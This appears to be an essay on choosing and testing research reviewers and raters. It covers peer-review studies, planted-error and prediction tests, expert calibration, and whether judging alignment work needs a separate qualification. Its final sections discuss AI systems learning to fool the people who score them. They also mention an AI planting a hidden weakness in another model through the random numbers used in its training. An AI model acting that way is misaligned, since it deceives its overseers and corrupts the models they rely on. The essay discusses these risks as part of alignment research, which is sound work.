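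Authors had a larger bias of their own. They rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even when the reviews were similar in length and other people had rated them about equally. Two people who rated the same pair of reviews also disagreed about which was better 28–32% of the time, excluding ties. Reviewers of papers at NeurIPS in 2016 disagreed at nearly the same rate, 25–30%.

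Inconsistent ratings can hide a real relationship. Goldberg and colleagues modelled each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = quality that raters agree on + the rater's general leniency + an opinion specific to that rating

For area chairs, the variances of the three parts were in the ratio 1 : 0.46 : 1.47, so the quality that raters agree on accounts for 1 ÷ 2.93, or 34%, of the variation in a single rating. If the true correlation between experience and review quality were 0.30, studies that used one such rating per review would on average find a correlation of 0.30 × √0.34, or about 0.18. This effect may explain some of the weak correlations in the medical studies.

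Even the part of the ratings that raters agree on may include shared biases, such as a preference for long reviews. Ratings still have some value, though. Goldberg and colleagues cite a medical study in which reviewers who found more planted errors tended to receive better grades from editors.

### Junior and senior reviewers in machine learning

*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) covers a year when the conference, now called NeurIPS, added a large group of author volunteers to its invited reviewers. Most of the 2,057 invited reviewers were senior researchers, while 70% of the 1,176 volunteers were doctoral students. The two groups gave papers almost identical average scores for quality, novelty and impact, but volunteers scored clarity slightly lower, by 0.08 standard deviations. Senior researchers, junior researchers and students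 did not differ significantly on any of the four scores.

The clearest difference was that senior researchers rated their own confidence 0.36 standard deviations higher than students did. Their higher confidence may have been justified, since two groups can give similar average scores without judging equally well. For example, two reviewers can give ten papers the same average score but rank them in opposite orders.

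Shah and colleagues therefore also checked how often reviewers within each group disagreed about which of two papers was better. They found no significant difference between the groups, but they had only 37 to 49 comparisons between volunteers for each score, so they could have missed a sizeable difference. They did not assess the text of the reviews. NeurIPS asked area chairs to do that in 2020, and Goldberg and colleagues report that the chairs rated invited reviewers no higher than those recruited from among the authors, and less experienced reviewers slightly higher than more experienced ones.

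*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) offers more recent but less direct evidence. It uses automated measures of how substantial, actionable and well-grounded reviews are, and reports no consistent decline in the median quality of reviews at computer science conferences. If experienced reviewers were much better than new ones, the median would probably have fallen as conferences grew and widened their reviewer pools. But the analysis compares venues and years, not individual reviewers, so something else, such as better reviewing instructions, could have offset a decline.

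### Choosing newcomers by a sample review

Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) selected reviewers for ICML 2020 by the quality of a trial review instead of by their record (*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*). They wrote to master's students and junior doctoral students at five large American universities and accepted all 200 people who replied. They gave each of the 187 who stated paper preferences one of 19 papers to review, and 134 returned a review. The papers' authors, the research team and an outside expert then evaluated the reviews without seeing the candidates' qualifications or the scores they had given the papers. The team invited 52 people whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them to review for the conference.

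Each of the 52 then reviewed three real submissions alongside the usual three reviewers. A senior researcher answered their questions, and the organisers asked them to correct common faults, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Area chairs graded reviews from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations) without knowing which group a reviewer belonged to. The newcomers averaged 2.26. Reviewers invited by the programme chairs averaged 2.11, and volunteers who had at least two papers at leading venues and had reviewed before averaged 2.02. Regular reviewers from the same five universities as the newcomers also averaged 2.11, so the newcomers' universities do not explain their higher average.

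Length bias probably explains part of the newcomers' lead, but probably not all of it. Their reviews were about two-thirds longer than those of regular reviewers. Their lead of 0.18 over all regular reviewers is about 9% of the distance between the lowest and highest grades, and padding raised grades by about the same share in Goldberg's experiment. But the padding nearly tripled the length of those reviews, and the newcomers presumably used some of their extra space to say something useful.

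The newcomers also had lighter loads, with three papers each against an average of 5.4 for regular reviewers, and their papers matched their expertise more closely. Most were reviewing for a major conference for the first time and may have tried harder than they would in later years. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore recommend adding such people to the regular pool rather than replacing it with them. The experiment is good evidence that careful selection, a light load and mentoring can together produce reviews that area chairs value, but it only weakly supports the claim that the newcomers were better judges of research.

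Comparing the candidates who were chosen with those who were not is more useful for setting criteria. Of all 134 candidates, 24% had the two papers that ICML required of its volunteers, as did 23% of the 52 who were chosen. The evaluators chose about 12 of the 32 candidates who met the publication requirement (38%) and about 40 of the 102 who did not (39%). Among these candidates, having two papers did not predict an excellent sample review, but the groups are small, so the true gap could be almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

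ICML also required volunteers to have reviewed for a leading conference. Only about six of the 52 met both requirements, so the usual rules would have turned away the other 46 or so. If the area chairs' grades are a fair guide, most of those rejections would have been mistakes.

### When two committees judge the same papers

Reviewers' judgements are hard to score because capable people often disagree about the same paper. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees differed on 203 of 882, or 23.0%.

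Because committees reject most papers, they would often agree by chance. In 2021 they accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed clearly less often, but one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

*The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees for 2021 disagree about as often as those in the NeurIPS experiment, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one conference.

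Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior volunteers who had handled the disputed papers why the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline. In other cases, experts disagreed about the value of the contribution, or one committee had found a wrong proof, a faulty method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the reviewers on each committee were unanimous, yet the two committees reached opposite decisions.

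These disagreements limit how well we can rank reviewers by how often their recommendations match conference decisions. Suppose Dina's recommendations match the decision 80% of the time in the long run, and Emil's match 70% of the time. If each reviews five papers, Emil will do at least as well as Dina about half the time. Each would need to review about 150 papers before the expected gap between them was twice its standard error, which would take 30 conferences at five papers each. Even then, a reviewer who recommended rejection because of a flaw that the committee missed would lose a point.

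Large groups of reviewers are easier to compare than individuals because random differences average out over thousands of reviews, so noise is unlikely to explain every weak result. If senior reviewers were much better, the NeurIPS and ICML ratings would probably have shown it, unless area chairs' grades fail to capture the difference.

The committee experiments also cast doubt on publications as a credential. If another committee would have rejected about half of a conference's accepted papers, having one paper there rather than none is partly luck. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment, and their *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) concludes that the field should rely less on top conference papers when it assesses researchers. A long record depends less on luck than a single acceptance does, because authors can resubmit. Luck matters most when the requirement is one or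 two papers, as is common in the rules for reviewers and raters.

### What the samples leave out

Apart from the novice experiment, all these studies compared people whom a journal or conference had already admitted as reviewers. A Harvard blog post about Callaham and Tercier's results, *Who makes a good peer reviewer?*, suggests that nearly everyone who might review for such a journal has enough intelligence and training to do it well. If so, differences in training among these reviewers would not matter much, although training could still distinguish them from everyone else.

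When a sample covers only a narrow part of a characteristic's range, the characteristic's correlation with an outcome becomes weaker, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose 12 people apply to review. Two have no papers, two have one, and so on up to five, and an organiser could score the quality of each person's judgement from 1 to 5.

| Papers published | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
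|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the weaker candidate | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Quality of the stronger candidate | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Among all 12 candidates, the correlation between number of papers and quality is 0.56. The organiser admits only the four people with at least four papers, and among them the correlation is 0.20, so a researcher who studied only those four might wrongly conclude that publications hardly matter. The requirement was useful, since the people admitted average 3.8 for quality and those turned away average 2.6. But it also led the organiser to mistakenly admit someone at 2.6 and reject someone at 4.2.

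An entry requirement does not distort every statistic. In the example, each extra paper goes with 0.4 more points of quality, both among all 12 candidates and among the four admitted. Differences in points are so a better guide than correlations if the relationship is the same above and below the requirement. It may not be, because the first two papers might teach a person a great deal about research and the next twenty very little.

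Dropping the worst reviewers also makes publications look less predictive than they are. If the organiser in the example kept only people who scored at least 3, whatever their publications, the gain per paper among them would fall from 0.4 to about 0.2. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* made a similar selection when it stopped using reviewers who regularly scored 1 or 2. Callaham and Tercier acknowledge that their sample does not represent everyone who might apply, and none of their reviewers was new to the journal.

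Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations to the papers submitted to it. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying the best ones. Entry rules for reviewers may similarly exclude people who would judge badly without showing which of the others judge best. No study of reviewers has tested this by admitting people who fall well below the usual requirements.

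The novice experiment comes closest, since anyone who replied could submit a sample review. But almost all the candidates were students or recent graduates of five leading universities, and they had volunteered to write an unpaid trial review. The experiment is therefore evidence about a publication requirement within that group, and doesn't show that people with no research training could review as well.

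### What a weak correlation justifies

These findings are a good reason not to rank people by seniority once they have met a reasonable entry requirement. They give no reason to expect a professor with 60 papers to write a better review than a postdoctoral researcher with three. An organiser choosing between the two would do better to ask which of them knows the paper's subject.

Callaham and Tercier recommend that journals grade all their reviews, because background predicts so little. Grading would help an organiser choose future reviewers only if people who review well once tend to do so again. The same must be true for rules that admit people on their reviewing record, such as ARR's, to work. García-Doval (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, asked Callaham and Tercier to use their data to test whether good reviewers stay good.

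The findings only weakly support abolishing entry requirements, because they show that more experience adds little among people who already have some and provide almost no evidence about people with none. The ICML experiment supports admitting candidates without publications if the organiser can collect a sample review and has someone able to judge it. Organisers who cannot do this have no evidence that dropping the publication requirement would be harmless.

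The results also apply more to people who write reviews than to people who only give scores. The newcomers at ICML did better partly because they put in more effort. They wrote more, and 92% of them had submitted at least one review by the first extended deadline, compared with 81% of regular reviewers. That effort makes a review more useful to authors and area chairs, but it may not help much when a rater only has to say which of two research plans is better. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that conferences could ask junior reviewers to check technical details such as proofs, and senior ones to judge a paper's wider importance. That division of labour is plausible, but each review received only a single overall grade, so we can't tell from the results whether senior researchers are better at judging importance.

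## Can the ability to judge research be tested directly?

People's backgrounds predict little about how well they review, so an organiser may do better to test their judgement. ICML did this in 2020 with trial reviews, but skilled readers had to grade each one. Other tests, such as finding the errors hidden in a paper or predicting the result of an experiment, can be graded more mechanically. Where nobody knows the right answer, an organiser can at least check whether each candidate's judgements are consistent with one another.

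### Finding planted errors

In a planted-error test, an organiser inserts mistakes into a paper and counts how many each candidate reports. The lie-detector study that Ana, Ben and Chloe rated had overlapping training and test questions. If an organiser had planted that overlap as the mistake, only Chloe would have scored a point.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on a *BMJ* trial of reviewer training in which 607 reviewers received three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29–33%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar trial at a general medical journal, in which 221 reviewers found an average of two weaknesses out of eight and 16% found none.

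A test this hard can still be useful if better judges score higher. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the first *BMJ* paper. If every reviewer had been equally likely to find any given error, luck would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. Luck therefore explains about half of the variance in scores. The rest reflects differences between reviewers, which may include effort and knowledge of the topic as well as judgement.

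In a 1998 study in *JAMA*, Callaham compared the number of flaws that 124 reviewers reported in a fictitious manuscript with the grades editors gave their ordinary reviews. The correlation was 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. How often reviewers agreed with the journal's decisions poorly predicted both their grades and the number of flaws they reported.

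A reviewer may score low because they stopped looking after finding enough errors to reject the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in one of the *BMJ*'s experiments. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper she was sent was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. The editors never asked her to, so a count of errors would have credited her with at most three. An organiser can avoid this by asking candidates to list every error, but the test will then reward thoroughness as well as the ability to recognise which flaws matter.

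Organisers also need to count false alarms, because a candidate who makes fifty complaints will probably hit some of the planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI systems. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, and the best one, GPT-5.5, caught 71 in 512 comments. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct.

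Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, made three altered copies of each of 15 machine-learning papers and included an unaltered copy of each to measure false alarms. Every altered copy contained one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. This design would also suit human candidates, but it makes scoring harder because real papers have mistakes of their own. Someone must check whether a complaint about an unaltered copy is a false alarm or identifies a real mistake.

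Planted errors mainly test whether a person can judge soundness. Zubeldia and colleagues left out significance and novelty because they are harder to measure.

### Predicting which idea worked

An organiser can test judgement of ideas by taking completed research and hiding the results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas for achieving the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. Candidates had to say which idea had done better in experiments. Both ideas in a pair came from a single conference paper, because different papers may test ideas under different conditions. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks (standard tests), and every pair had results on at least three.

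Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. They had published 18.6 papers on average, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging. The majority vote of each group of five was right for 48.9% of the pairs (22 of 45), no better than chance. An AI system scored 64.4% (29 of 45). It combined a paper search tool with a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. The 45 pairs were harder than most, and the system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585.

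The experts' score is weaker evidence against them than it looks. If their majority votes had a 60% chance of being right on each pair, they would still get 22 or fewer of the 45 pairs right about 9% of the time. They also spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

The experiment provides even less evidence about who the best judges were. Wen and colleagues chose the most accurate expert on each topic, and together these five people scored 60.0%. But that score comes from the same answers used to choose them, only about nine per person. If five people each judged nine pairs by tossing a coin, the most accurate would be right about 69% of the time on average, so the 60.0% is no evidence that any of the experts had skill.

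The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. But each expert's own vote counted toward the result, so five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. The experts may also have shared some mistaken beliefs. Wen and colleagues found that the experts often preferred a mathematically complex idea when the simpler one had worked better.

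Current AI models can make some predictions of this kind without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Half of the changes were intended to improve the results and half to worsen them. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, and the weakest of the five models tested did so for 69%. The 82% is not comparable with the experts' 48.9%, because no people took this test and because predicting the effect of one change to a program differs from choosing between two published ideas.

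A test like this is fair only if the outcome depends on the idea and not on who programmed it. Bansal and colleagues checked this by having two AI models carry out the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas gave nearly the same result both times. But many changes had such small effects that their direction may have depended on how the data was divided. A test should leave these out, because the recorded answer may be due to chance.

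Repeating experiments shows how much luck affects the results. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of their experiments nine more times each. They estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, compared with 0.608 for someone who always predicted that the score would stay the same. About a third of the simple forecaster's error was therefore unavoidable.

Organisers can also take outcomes from online leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses leaderboards to build a large set of comparisons but warns that their records may contain errors. All these tests reward people who can predict what will work, but they don't show whether a candidate can recognise which problems are worth solving.

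### Measuring calibration

A rater should also know how much to trust their own judgement. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke developed a way to measure this, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call the classical model. It treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis that data can support or contradict. Researchers have used it for questions such as how much disease comes from contaminated food and how far the sea will rise.

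The organiser starts with "seed" questions, whose answers are numbers that the experts do not know. A seed question for a research rater could be how many points a new training method will add to a benchmark score. As *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* explains, experts usually give three numbers for each question. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.

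The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For 20 questions, the ideal counts are therefore 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these targets by at least as much through bad luck:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of true values that should fall in range i, sᵢ is the share that did, and χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose Fatima's counts are 3, 7, 8 and 2. Her calibration score is 0.27, so her misses could easily be bad luck. Greg's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of the true values fell outside the limits he was 90% sure of, and his score is 0.00014.

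Calibration alone would reward people who give enormous ranges for everything, so the classical model also includes an information score, which is higher when an expert's estimates are more concentrated than a broad background range. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* explains that an expert's combined score is the product of the two, and that experts whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold get no weight. If Greg's information score were 2 and Fatima's 1, Fatima's combined score would still be almost a thousand times higher. Differences in calibration typically outweigh differences in information in this method, since *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes even a twofold difference in information as very noticeable.

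Weighting experts this way has a mixed record. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that it outperformed equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but these comparisons used the same questions that had set the weights. Even when four-fifths of the questions were used to set the weights and the rest to test them, the weighted panels were only 75% as statistically accurate as equally weighted panels, though their estimates were about twice as informative. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, conclude that the weighted panels are better on both measures overall. The results from separate test questions are more relevant to new questions, and they suggest that organisers trade some accuracy for more precise estimates.

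An organiser could use the same scores to decide whose ratings count most, without turning anyone away. But the classical model needs estimates of quantities that someone will eventually measure, and research raters usually give preferences or marks out of ten. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, also call the method fairly demanding to carry out.

### Testing without an answer key

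Sometimes nobody knows which research plan is best, a particular problem in alignment research. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, needs no right answers. The organiser gives a rater several items, then gives them the same items again, and calculates:

CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much the rater's scores differ between items, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the rater scores the same item again. The inventors did not specify exactly how to measure either one. One option is to divide the variance of the items' average scores by the average variance among repeated scores of the same item.

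Suppose Hana scores three plans from 1 to 10, twice each. She gives the first plan 9 and then 7, the second 6 and then 4, and the third 3 and then 1. The plans average 8, 5 and 2, which have a variance of 9. The variance between repeats is 2 for each plan, so Hana's index is 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5. Ivan gives the plans 7 and 5, 6 and 4, and 5 and 3. His repeat scores also have a variance of 2 for each plan, but his averages of 6, 5 and 4 have a variance of only 1, so his index is 0.5.

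A consistent rater can still be wrong. If the plans are nine, five and two pages long and Jonas gives one point per page, he will repeat his scores exactly. His inconsistency will be zero and his index infinite, although he has not judged the research at all. The preference for padded reviews at NeurIPS shows that this danger is realistic.

*Performance-based assessment of expertise* recommends the CWS index for fields with no gold standard and applies it to three earlier studies of experts. In realistic simulations, air traffic controllers with higher scores made fewer errors, such as letting aircraft get too close together. The index did less well in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in which pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk of flying in various kinds of weather. Scores did not differ significantly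 between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. Either the pilots' training had not improved their judgement of weather, or the index did not detect what they had learned.

CWS is better for rejecting raters than for admitting them. When a rater reverses a choice between two plans, one of the two answers must be wrong. Someone who reverses 30% of their choices gives a wrong answer at least 15% of the time, but someone who never reverses a choice could still be wrong every time. The test also doubles the reading, and the organiser must disguise the repeats or wait long enough for raters to forget their first score.

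### How long does a test need to be?

A short test admits many weak judges by luck, especially if most applicants are weak. Suppose a test has 40 questions with two possible answers each, like those used by Wen and colleagues, and the pass mark is 26. Good judges answer each question correctly 75% of the time and weak ones 55% of the time. If p is a judge's accuracy, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(40, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 26 to 40

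C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the judge gets right. The formula gives 94.6% for good judges and 13.3% for weak ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 applicants, a fifth of whom are good judges, and compares the result with that of a longer test.

| Test | Good judges who pass, of 200 | Weak judges who pass, of 800 | Share of those passing who are good |
|---|---|---|---|
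| 40 questions, pass mark 26 | 189 (95%) | 106 (13%) | 64% |
| 100 questions, pass mark 65 | 198 (99%) | 22 (3%) | 90% |

The shorter test rejects 87% of the weak judges who take it, but over a third of the people who pass are still weak judges. If only 5% of applicants were good judges, the proportion of good judges among those who pass would fall to 27%. Requiring a degree or publication before the test could therefore still be useful if it raised the proportion of good judges among applicants.

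The 100-question test is much better than the 40-question one, but at the nine minutes per pair that Wen's experts spent, it takes about 15 hours, compared with about six. An organiser could instead give everyone 40 questions and give those who pass another 40, with the same pass mark. About 93% of those who passed both rounds would be good judges, and the organiser would collect only about 52,000 answers, rather than the 100,000 needed for the longer test. But the two rounds together would reject 11% of the good judges, while the 100-question test would reject 1%.

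These results depend heavily on the accuracy assumed for good judges, and 75% may be optimistic given how badly the experts did on Wen's pairs. If good judges were right only 60% of the time and weak ones guessed, the 40-question test would reject 68% of the good judges.

### Wrong answers in the key

An organiser who marks candidates against an answer key can mark correct answers wrong, because the key itself may contain mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from leading researchers and gave them to AI systems. They at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the researchers and found subtle mistakes in the researchers' own solutions. Astra was right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

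Other physics tests had more errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts checked two sets of questions written by other experts and found faults in 86 of 202 questions in one set and 30 of 50 in the other. Without the faulty questions in the first set, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%. A human applicant who originally scored 47% would probably have been rejected without further review.

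Errors in the answer key hurt good judges more than weak ones. Suppose one in ten answers in the key to the 40-question test is wrong. A judge who is right 75% of the time will match the key 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), while a weak judge's rate falls only from 55% to 54%. The test then rejects 19% of good judges instead of 5%. The proportion of good judges among those who pass hardly changes, so an organiser who looks only at them would not notice the problem.

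Checking an answer key takes a lot of work but makes it more accurate. Wen and colleagues had 16 students compare their extracted results with the original papers and gave them a bonus for catching one another's mistakes. The most common error was to misread whether a higher or lower number was better, for example by treating a high error rate as a success. Over four rounds of checking, the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. AI models could do such checks more cheaply, but they tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared errors made it worth only about two independent votes.

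An organiser can also ask candidates to explain their answers and have an expert re-examine the questions that the strongest candidates get wrong. Chandra and colleagues found their errors in roughly this way. This takes less work than checking every question, but it misses errors in the answer key when the candidates give the same wrong answer.

### Leaks, AI help and old results

Once test questions become public, candidates can learn the answers without improving their judgement. Litvak published his 100 planted errors knowing that this would end their use as a test, but anyone can repeat the exercise with ten new papers. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to avoid such leaks. Replacing leaked tasks would be slow, since the tasks took an average of about 30 hours each to design and build. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the answer key.

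Retakes weaken a test even if each attempt has new questions. If applicants could take the 40-question test up to three times and needed to pass only once, a weak judge's chance of passing would rise from 13% to 35%. Only 42% of those who passed would then be good judges. A one-attempt rule like AfterQuery's prevents this, but it doesn't stop applicants from sharing questions.

Applicants can also have an AI model take the test for them. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the two best systems found 77% and 81% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers, and most of the systems tested had false-alarm rates below 10%. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30% of the major errors, although the papers and errors were very different. Litvak paid only about 30 cents per paper to use GPT-5.5. Prediction tests have the same weakness. A weak judge who copied answers from a model that was right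 82% of the time would pass the 40-question test more than 99% of the time.

Supervising candidates is the most direct remedy, but it costs more and makes it harder to recruit people around the world. Another approach is to use questions that models find difficult. In Litvak's study, every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. But such questions are unlikely to work for long, because at least one system caught each of the other 93 errors, and newer models have since appeared. An organiser could also give every candidate the same AI-written review and score only what they correct or add. That would resemble the job if raters may use AI, but none of these studies has tried it with human candidates.

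In tests made from old results, candidates may also remember an outcome instead of predicting it. Wen and colleagues discarded three answers from experts who had already read about both ideas. Someone who had read only the newer paper might also have known the result, since both ideas in a pair came from the same paper's experiments. A candidate could therefore outscore a better judge just by having read more papers.

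The classical model's ideal question avoids this problem. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes it as one whose answer nobody knows when the experts respond but which becomes known later. An organiser could ask candidates to predict the results of experiments that are still running. This works well for raters who will stay for months, since their predictions can be scored once the results arrive, but it is too slow for a company that needs raters next week.

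New experiments give faster answers but cost more. Wen and colleagues tested their AI system on 33 then-unpublished comparisons from projects that Si and colleagues had organised, and it scored 63.6%. Those projects took an average of 103 hours each, so a 40-question test that needed a new project for each question would take over 4,000 hours. Having candidates direct the experiments themselves is also expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of one expert's attempt at $9,123.

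AI agents can now produce new questions for much less. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, models proposed the changes and ran the experiments, and an organiser could use models the same way to make a new test for each group of applicants. This has worked so far for small experiments with clear numerical scores, so a test made this way would favour people who are good at improving benchmark results.

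## Does judging alignment research take a different qualification?

An organiser can test a rater on finished experiments by hiding the results. Much alignment research has no results to hide, because it concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a good judge of machine learning is also a good judge of alignment work. Ordinary machine-learning expertise is probably enough to check most alignment experiments. It is a weaker qualification for judging arguments about future systems, or for deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe.

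### The case for a separate qualification

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that people who don't understand alignment can't tell which answers deserve a reward when they train an AI system to do alignment research for them. Trial and error won't help, since they don't notice when an answer is bad. He compares them to the client in a comedy video who asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client doesn't know that this is impossible, so he can't tell an honest expert from one who hands him something that merely looks right. Levy similarly objected to Goldman that it takes expertise to pick out experts.

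Wentworth gives an example of a mistake a competent engineer could make. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal activity and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them, so they can trust its answer. The inspection was correct, but a prediction of likely text is no evidence that the plan is good. Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who hope to hand alignment over to AI would spot this mistake, but expects real mistakes to be subtler.

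Wentworth also thinks that partial knowledge helps, so a rater need not be a full expert. But the knowledge has to concern systems much more intelligent than people, which is narrower than what usually passes for alignment expertise. Chi Nguyen draws a similar distinction in a post summarised in PulseAugur's *AI Safety Community Focuses Little on Core Alignment Research*, pointing out that most people in AI safety work on subjects other than core alignment, such as evaluations of what models can do, risk assessment and policy. By Wentworth's standard, a few years in AI safety would not qualify someone.

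Another argument is that alignment researchers lack feedback on whether their judgements are right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, note that nobody can safely release a dangerous AI system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as a model's honesty in tests, and then judge how much these reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they lack clear criteria and that people get them systematically wrong. A panel of leading physicists in 1880, for example, would probably have agreed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and been wrong. Physicists eventually learned of their mistake through experiments, but a mistaken safety assessment may come to light only after a company has released a dangerous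 system. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, which developers can eventually check against a measure as simple as revenue.

Judging a whole body of evidence is harder still. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. But if half of each test's failures come from a false assumption shared by all three, they will all miss it about 5% of the time. The study behind each test could meet a conference's standards, and a rater who reads the studies one at a time could approve all three without noticing the shared assumption.

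Respected alignment researchers reject one another's research programmes. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, complaining that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another leading researcher, even though both were honest. Carlsmith adds that anyone who wants AI systems to match the best human alignment research must therefore say whose idea of "best" they mean.

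### The case against it

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) defended OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research partly by arguing that judging work is easier than producing it. He gave the examples of football fans, who can see which team is winning without being able to play, and shoppers, who can compare phones they could never build. He also cited NeurIPS, where a paper may take over 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet two committees agreed on 77% of decisions. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because chance would have produced about 65% agreement.

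Leike's better argument is that if researchers couldn't recognise good alignment work, someone who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it alone. A reader who reviewed Wentworth's essay makes the same point, adding that an idea is easier to understand than to invent. This is a good reason to think that some people can recognise a solution, but it doesn't follow that the average conference reviewer can, or that anyone can do so in a few hours.

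The argument is also weaker when an AI system has learned to please its judges. A commenter on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that rewarding strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards those that fool the reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, summarises the broader worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out". So a rater whose scores will train a model needs to be better than one who advises an area chair, because the model will learn to exploit the rater's weaknesses, while the area chair can correct for them.

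Even without such training, AI-written work may require a more careful judge. Carlsmith points out that people who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to do good research. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they must rely more on the work itself. For example, Leike says an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in that model's training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read the training code and approve it.

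### Where each case holds

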